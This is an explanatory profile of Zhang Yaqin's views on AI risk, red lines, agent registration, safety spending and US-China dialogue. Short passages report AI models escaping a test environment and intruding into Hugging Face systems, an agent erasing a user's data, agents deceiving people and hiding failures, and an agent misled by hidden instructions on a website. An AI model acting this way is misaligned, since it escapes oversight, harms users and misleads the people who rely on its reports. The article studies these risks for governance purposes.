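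Delay matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user or withdraw the model, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the parameters. Users can then also strip out the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The signatories therefore recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, so that users have less to recover. They regarded this only as a way to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities while researchers develop stronger safeguards.

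The open release of AI models is a sensitive subject in China, where many of the leading open-weight developers are based. Fu Ying, the former diplomat who leads Tsinghua's security centre, disagreed publicly with Bengio about it in February 2025. Singer and colleagues recount that Bengio had warned that releasing ever more powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu granted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. The London text is compatible with both positions, since it would delay the riskiest open releases without banning open models.

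The forecast for biology has no date. The signatories wrote that within two years, frontier systems had gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in laboratory work. By mid-2025, the systems could also help non-experts with some laboratory steps. The signatories wanted companies that make DNA to be required to screen orders for dangerous sequences. They also wanted governments to have early access to risky models, and oversight to be stricter for riskier models, as it already is for laboratories that handle more dangerous microbes. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate these measures.

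### CnAISDA and China's other safety advocates

Several of Zhang's co-signatories also built the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Eight institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), the founders were Tsinghua, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute, and two state research bodies, CAICT and CCID.

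CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. British and American institutes test models themselves, but CnAISDA leaves testing to its members. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff or budget, and its telephone number and address were Tsinghua's. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) found no clear sign that it was a government office. In July 2025 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said that CnAISDA's members had set it up with government support. Concordia AI called this the first public confirmation by an official. The association therefore has the state's backing but no evident power over developers. In July 2026 it gathered more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants in Shanghai to discuss how to evaluate frontier models and recognise each other's safety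 standards.

Zhang appears to be linked to the association indirectly, through Tsinghua's membership. Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped build the association (Yao, Xue, Fu, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences) and do not mention Zhang in that role.

Zhang comes from industry, which sets him apart from three of them. Yao has the most scientific prestige, and President Xi Jinping has praised him in a public letter. Yao also gives the starkest warnings. In 2024 he told a conference in Shanghai that people were creating a far more powerful species and would be eliminated if they did nothing. Xue has the closest ties to policy. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the body that issued national ethical norms in 2021 requiring that AI always stay under human control. Zeng sits on a national AI governance committee, has warned the UN Security Council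 of extinction, and directs a Beijing institute that tests Chinese models. Zhang's best-documented official role in this field is international, as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned and Bengio chairs. He brings the group his standing with the companies that would have to pay for safety, including the spending he asked for at Oxford.

### What governments have taken up

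The clearest trace of the statements in China is a document that CnAISDA presented at its launch. In Beijing the scientists had wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". CnAISDA wanted the international community to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", and the two passages are even more alike in Chinese. The document also calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds, both in nearly the same words as the Venice statement. The resemblance is probably because Yao and Xue had signed the Venice statement and were on the programme for the launch.

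The Shanghai AI Laboratory has turned the idea into tests. In July 2025, it published a framework with Concordia AI that sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. The laboratory also checked 18 leading models against them.

The influence on the state is harder to establish. Chinese officials attended the Beijing meeting, and Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* quotes the Financial Times as calling their attendance a signal of "tacit official endorsement". In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for risk warning and emergency response systems, which resemble the Venice proposals. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, Xi first mentioned loss of control over AI, as far as is known, in a speech in July 2026. But the forum's contributors doubted that he meant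 what the scientists mean, because a party essay published the day before used human control in a wider sense that included preserving people's own judgement. The norms of 2021 show that Chinese officials worried about control before IDAIS existed. The scientists may have supplied wording and detail for a concern the government already had.

Binding rules have lagged behind statements about AI risk. China requires companies to assess generative AI, but Singer and colleagues found that the assessments mainly concerned politically sensitive content. By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments. According to the bulletin 网信产业动态周报, the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization was signed in Shanghai in July 2026. The organization might become the kind of international body the scientists asked for, but when China proposed it a year earlier, its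 first two goals were cooperation on innovation and help for countries that lag behind in AI.

The statements have had less influence in the United States. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025, and Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. At a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026, the American speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The submissions to that meeting suggest that the problem extends beyond one administration, since governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

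### Whether AI has crossed a red line

The signatories have not said that any of the Beijing lines has been crossed, but their later statements come close to saying so. A system that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system has much of the capability that the line on cyberattacks forbids, provided it can do all of this without human help. The London signatories cited controlled studies in which AI gave people "substantial virology uplift" in writing protocols. The Beijing line on weapons forbids substantial help with designing them, and writing a protocol is only part of that work. The behaviour the signatories described in Shanghai would cross the line on deception if it were consistent, but they did not claim that it was.

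The Shanghai laboratory tested 18 models in 2025 and found that none had crossed a red line, but it used its own definitions, and the models were older than those the London signatories had in mind. The disagreement is partly about how to define the red lines, and no institution has the authority to settle it. Under the Oxford proposal, every copy of a model that crossed a line would be shut down immediately. Without an agreed test and a regulator to apply it, the developer could keep selling the model.

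### Do the statements matter if they bind nobody?

The statements do not bind governments or companies, and signatories have called three times since 2023 for a third of research budgets to go to AI safety with no means of enforcing it. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* cites the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met, as a precedent. The conferences' work on arms control won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. They were not binding either, but they gave the two sides common technical ground before their governments were ready to negotiate.

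The precedent supports the modest claim that scientists' work is useful once governments have a motive to sign treaties. The nuclear powers had that motive because they feared each other's weapons. Washington and Beijing also see AI as a source of growth and military strength, which gives them more reason to resist a treaty. Still, CnAISDA's launch document shows that a national institution can adopt ideas from the meetings without one. The London signatories have accepted part of the objection, since only governments can conclude the legal compact they want.

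## Zhang's own case on risk, regulation and progress

Zhang has set out his views in speeches, articles, interviews and a 2025 book, 智能涌现. His views have changed since 2023. Around the first IDAIS meeting, he mainly asked governments and companies to spend more on safety research. By March 2024 he had classified the risks and made five proposals. In late 2025 he wrote that deceptive models were already a problem, and in 2026 his main subject was agents and who is responsible for them.

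Zhang has stayed an optimist throughout. In June 2026 he told the television host Yang Lan that optimists create the world, according to 中金在线's *探寻人工智能 2026上线｜杨澜对话张亚勤* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares developing AI to raising a tiger, and Zhang said he was confident that people could make the tiger lovable and obedient.

### The information, physical and biological worlds

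Zhang divides AI by what it acts on. Information intelligence deals with text, images and sound. Physical intelligence operates robots, cars, drones and infrastructure. Biological intelligence works with living things, for example through an interface between a brain and a computer. An example of the risk in each:

- Information: people had used AI to imitate Joe Biden and Donald Trump, which could distort an American election. Zhang mentions this in a 2024 text published by Tsinghua AIR.
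- Physical: agents with access to a power grid or a nuclear plant malfunction, with catastrophic results. Zhang described this danger to Ge (2026), in *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*.
- Biological: Zhang expects people to control artificial hands with brain signals within about ten years. A system that misread the signals could injure the wearer.

Zhang told the China Development Forum, a government conference in Beijing, on 24 March 2024 that the risk was still manageable but would rise quickly as AI moved from the information world into the physical and biological worlds, Yicai reported. The forum's official summary gives his example, which is that language models tend to state falsehoods with confidence. A person can check a false answer on a screen before acting on it. A self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian acts on the mistake at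 once, and every car with the same software may make the same mistake. An AI error that affects a patient's body may do permanent damage.

Zhang has not kept to one list of risks:

| Date | Main risks | Place of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | False information; errors carried into machines and living things; AI connected to finance, armies and power grids | Not named in the official summary |
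| 2024, AIR text | Faked media; harm in the physical and biological worlds; a threat to human survival | A cause of physical and biological harm, alongside misuse |
| Late 2025 | Weapons; deceptive models; unpredictable agents; weak governance | Models that escape constraints and resist oversight |
| June 2026 | Technical failure; misuse; disruption of society | Not named, but closest to technical failure |

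The three worlds classify harm by where it occurs rather than by its cause, so loss of control doesn't fit clearly into any one of them. It can happen entirely in software. In July 2026, China News Service reported that OpenAI had admitted that two of its models broke out of an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Misuse also crosses the boundaries between worlds, because someone can use information, in the form of instructions, to make a pathogen.

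The order of the worlds therefore does not reliably predict which dangers will come first. The cyberattacks that most worried the London signatories, including Zhang, do not require robots. The division into worlds is more useful for deciding how thoroughly to test a system before connecting it to machinery or a patient.

Zhang said more about the causes in *抓住人工智能大机遇* (2025), an editorial for the journal 科技导报. He wrote that the risk of people misusing AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes had risen from low to medium, though he did not say whose rating scale he was using. He also wrote that deception and resistance to human oversight were becoming more pronounced, especially in new versions of models. He added that agents could set off chain reactions and that international efforts to manage these risks were weakening.

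According to the editorial, the length of task that AI can handle also doubles every seven months, which is about an elevenfold increase in two years. The unit cost of running a model falls by 90% each year. At that rate, a cyberattack that needed a million yuan of computing would cost a thousand yuan three years later. Zhang presented the falling cost as good news for industry and did not apply it to attackers, but the trend supports the forecast he later signed in London.

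### Labels, tiers and registration

In the 2024 AIR text, Zhang disagreed with technologists who want to finish building large models before governments regulate them. He thought officials should take part from the start, because it might be too late if they waited.

His simplest proposal is for companies to label AI-generated content, including digital humans, as they label advertisements. He admitted that labels on advertisements had become harder to see. Labels would stop people from mistaking a company's digital presenter for a person, but they would do little against someone who fakes a candidate's voice, since a forger can leave the label off or use software that does not add one.

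Chinese rules have taken up this proposal more fully than any other. Since 1 September 2025, China's measures on labelling synthetic content have required visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* describes a draft that would require providers of human-like AI to tell users clearly that they are dealing with AI and to remind them after two hours of continuous use. According to Zhao, a lawyer at Rimon, new measures on human-like AI were among three regulatory steps China took in July 2026.

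Zhang also wants tiered regulation. Ordinary models would need little supervision. Developers of frontier models (his example was OpenAI's video generator Sora) would have to submit them for evaluation and accept limits on where they are used. He also repeated the Oxford demand for compulsory registration. In his signed paper of 6 June 2024, *人工智能发展的一些观点*, he also calls for strict standards for medicine and driving.

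China adopted part of this in May 2026, when three government bodies issued a policy on AI agents. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that fields such as healthcare and public safety would have mandatory standards, filing with the government and product recalls, while low-risk fields would regulate themselves. Because these tiers depend on where an agent is used, they could catch an untested medical agent but miss a general-purpose model that is sold for office work and is also very good at hacking. Zhang's tier for frontier models would cover such a model, if regulators could agree on how to measure ability.

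### An identity for every agent

On 25 March 2026, Zhang told the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China, that every agent must have a clear responsible entity, according to GMT8 Press' *This year can be called the first year of AI intelligent entities* (2026). He had made the same proposal for robots in 2024. A robot would count as a subordinate of a person, company or other legal entity, to which investigators could trace any harm. He applied the rule to software as well as machines.

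Suppose that a shop uses an agent to order stock, and the agent pays 80,000 yuan to a fraudulent supplier. Under Zhang's proposal, the case might go like this:

1. The payment record includes the agent's registered identity. The bank looks it up and finds the shop that owns the agent and the platform that runs it.
2. The bank turns to the shop. The agent has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it.
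3. The shop and the platform examine the agent's logs. If the shop had set a limit of 5,000 yuan and the platform failed to enforce it, the shop has a good claim against the platform. If the shop set no limit, its claim is weaker.
4. The logs might also show that the supplier's website contained hidden instructions that tricked the agent. The fraudster is then to blame, but has probably not registered anything.

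The registry only shows whom to approach first. Dividing the loss requires reliable logs and a law on liability. A researcher at a police institute told China Youth Daily in October 2026 that the people, organisations and platforms behind an agent must bear the legal responsibility, which leaves open how they should share it. Economic Daily reported in July that Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of China's industry ministry, had described responsibility for agents that sign contracts or carry out transactions as an unsolved problem. He also warned that agents imitate people so well that checks based on identity may stop working.

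An identity does not prevent the first loss either. China Youth Daily also reported the case of a Tsinghua student who told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside an isolated environment. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and erased all the data. The agent's owner was already known. Registration might have made the owner more careful about what the agent could access, which is probably its main preventive value. It would do little about an agent that copies itself to other servers, or one that a criminal runs from a downloaded model.

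Chinese policy has moved towards the idea but has not yet made it mandatory. The agent guidelines, which Xinhua (2026) reported on 8 May, discuss research into registration platforms and digital identities for agents, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. In September the government issued the third version of its AI safety framework, which China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) discussed as a response to the risks of agents.

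### A tenth of AI spending

Zhang proposes a figure of 10% for safety spending. The earliest dated use is in Yicai's 25 March 2024 report on his speech at the China Development Forum the day before. The forum's official summary mentions more spending on risk research but no percentage. In the June paper, the figure became "10% or more" of investment in large models, and Zhang applied it to companies, national research foundations and research institutions, which would include AIR.

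This is much less than the third that he and others had asked for at Oxford five months earlier, although that was a share of AI research budgets rather than of all investment in large models. A company investing 1 billion yuan in large models, including 600 million for research, would owe 100 million under Zhang's rule and 200 million under the Oxford one. He has not explained the difference, but he may have thought companies were more likely to accept a tenth.

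The money would pay for policy studies and for technical work, such as making models easier to interpret. It would give more researchers a reason to work on safety, and Zhang wanted the best researchers to do so. But unless someone defined and audited the spending, a company could count ordinary reliability work towards the 10 percent. It could also spend the full amount, learn that its model was dangerous and still release it. No known Chinese rule requires companies to spend a fixed share on safety.

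### Dialogue between the United States and China

Zhang argues for international dialogue partly because AI crosses national borders. In the June 2024 paper he proposed joint laboratories, shared technical standards and a standing mechanism to coordinate on safety and data privacy. He worried that differences between national policies would themselves cause technical and ethical problems. By late 2025 he thought geopolitics was holding cooperation back. In June 2026 he advised Chinese companies abroad to work on public health, climate change and ageing, where rivalry between states matters less.

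Critics reply that rivals will not restrain themselves. Chen, a DeepSeek researcher quoted by DIGITIMES, thought a slowdown unlikely because "everyone is trying to profit from it". According to an essay published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, there is also reason for distrust because nobody can prove which AI risk is the greatest, so each power can emphasise the one that suits it. In the essay's account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes American companies look like essential partners in controlling them.

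The objection is strong against any plan for both countries to slow down, since each would lose if it slowed alone. It is weaker against much of what scientists can do together. A method for detecting deception is useful to a Chinese laboratory even if no American laboratory adopts it, and a warning about a new kind of attack helps whoever receives it. Both governments also have reason to keep dangerous models from terrorists. Zhang has not drawn this distinction himself, but most of his proposals for cooperation, other than the red lines, do not depend on mutual restraint.

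Governments have also shown some willingness to talk. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which China and the United States both signed, calls many AI risks "inherently international in nature" (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin official talks on AI, two years after the last ones. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, which is similar to the concern in the London statement. The newsletter Pekingnology cited reports that the first round would be in mid-September.

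### His forecasts

In the June 2024 paper, Zhang expected general AI within 15 to 20 years, or between 2039 and 2044. He predicted that AI would pass a "new Turing test" within five years for language, images, sound and video, within ten for the physical world and within twenty for the biological one. As of late 2026, the five-year forecast looks too slow, because frontier systems were already doing expert software work quickly when he signed the London statement in April. Even 2039 is very late for general AI if the term covers only intellectual work, but Zhang's dates are later partly because his definition includes robots and living things.

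Zhang has been less consistent in his predictions about self-driving cars and robots. In 2024 he wrote that self-driving would have its "ChatGPT moment" in 2025, when a driverless car would match an experienced driver in a big city with complex traffic. In late 2025 he predicted a "DeepSeek moment" for self-driving by 2030. He did not change his forecast that 10% of new cars in 2030 would be able to drive themselves without human supervision in at least some conditions. In June 2026 he told Ge that the underlying technology for self-driving was mature, that physical AI as a whole needed about five more years, and that homes were still too complicated for most robots.

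In 2024 Zhang predicted that robots would outnumber people within ten years, but in the 2026 interview he said only that they "may eventually" do so. For robots to pass 8 billion in ten years, factories would have to make an average of 800 million a year, roughly nine times the world's output of motor vehicles. The 2024 forecast is plausible only if "robot" includes very simple devices or software.

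In late 2025, Zhang also expected competition to leave eight to ten companies with globally influential frontier models by 2026, three or four of them Chinese. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China alone, so the wider market has not shrunk to a handful. Most of these models are nowhere near the frontier, however, so the count is consistent with his forecast. He has since become less certain about which companies will lead. In June 2026 he told Yang Lan that the biggest AI company in five years might be one that nobody had heard of yet.

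### Open models and company ties

Zhang's hopes for China rest partly on open models. In the 2025 editorial, he expected about 80% of the AI industry's ecosystem to be open-source, and said open source spreads knowledge and makes it easier for newcomers to innovate. He argued that Chinese companies should compete through efficiency, new model designs and low prices, and used DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight, as his example of a leap in language AI. According to Tsinghua AIR, he said in a December 2025 lecture, which drew nearly 3.5 million viewers, that China could lead the fourth industrial revolution.

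Four months later he signed the London statement, which calls for delaying the riskiest open-weight releases. The text published by Tsinghua AIR also describes the safeguards on such models as "fragile and routinely bypassed". The two positions are compatible if most of Zhang's 80% are models too weak to be dangerous. They conflict when a Chinese company wants to release a frontier model openly, and the conflict grows as open models improve. The risks apply to Chinese models too. The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that agents built on them have deceived people, evaded restrictions and hidden failures.

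Zhang's older proposals make the problem harder because the 2024 AIR text repeats the Oxford demand to immediately shut down every copy of a system that crosses a red line, and copies of an open-weight model may be on thousands of private computers. He also wrote there that governance matters equally for open and closed models, but he has not publicly explained how he would shut down the copies on those computers or which open releases he would delay.

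Zhang wants researchers, companies and governments to advance together rather than as opponents, and on that view working with developers is a way to make them safer. His interview with Yang Lan came from Toutiao, a news platform owned by ByteDance, AIR's research partner, and China Mobile sponsored it. In it he praised China's digital infrastructure and spoke of taming the tiger. Nothing in the published account suggests that either company influenced his answers, and he has put his name to demands that would cost AI developers a great deal. But he has not said publicly what he would do if a partner's interests conflicted with a safety warning, for instance if ByteDance wanted to release a model that he thought should wait.
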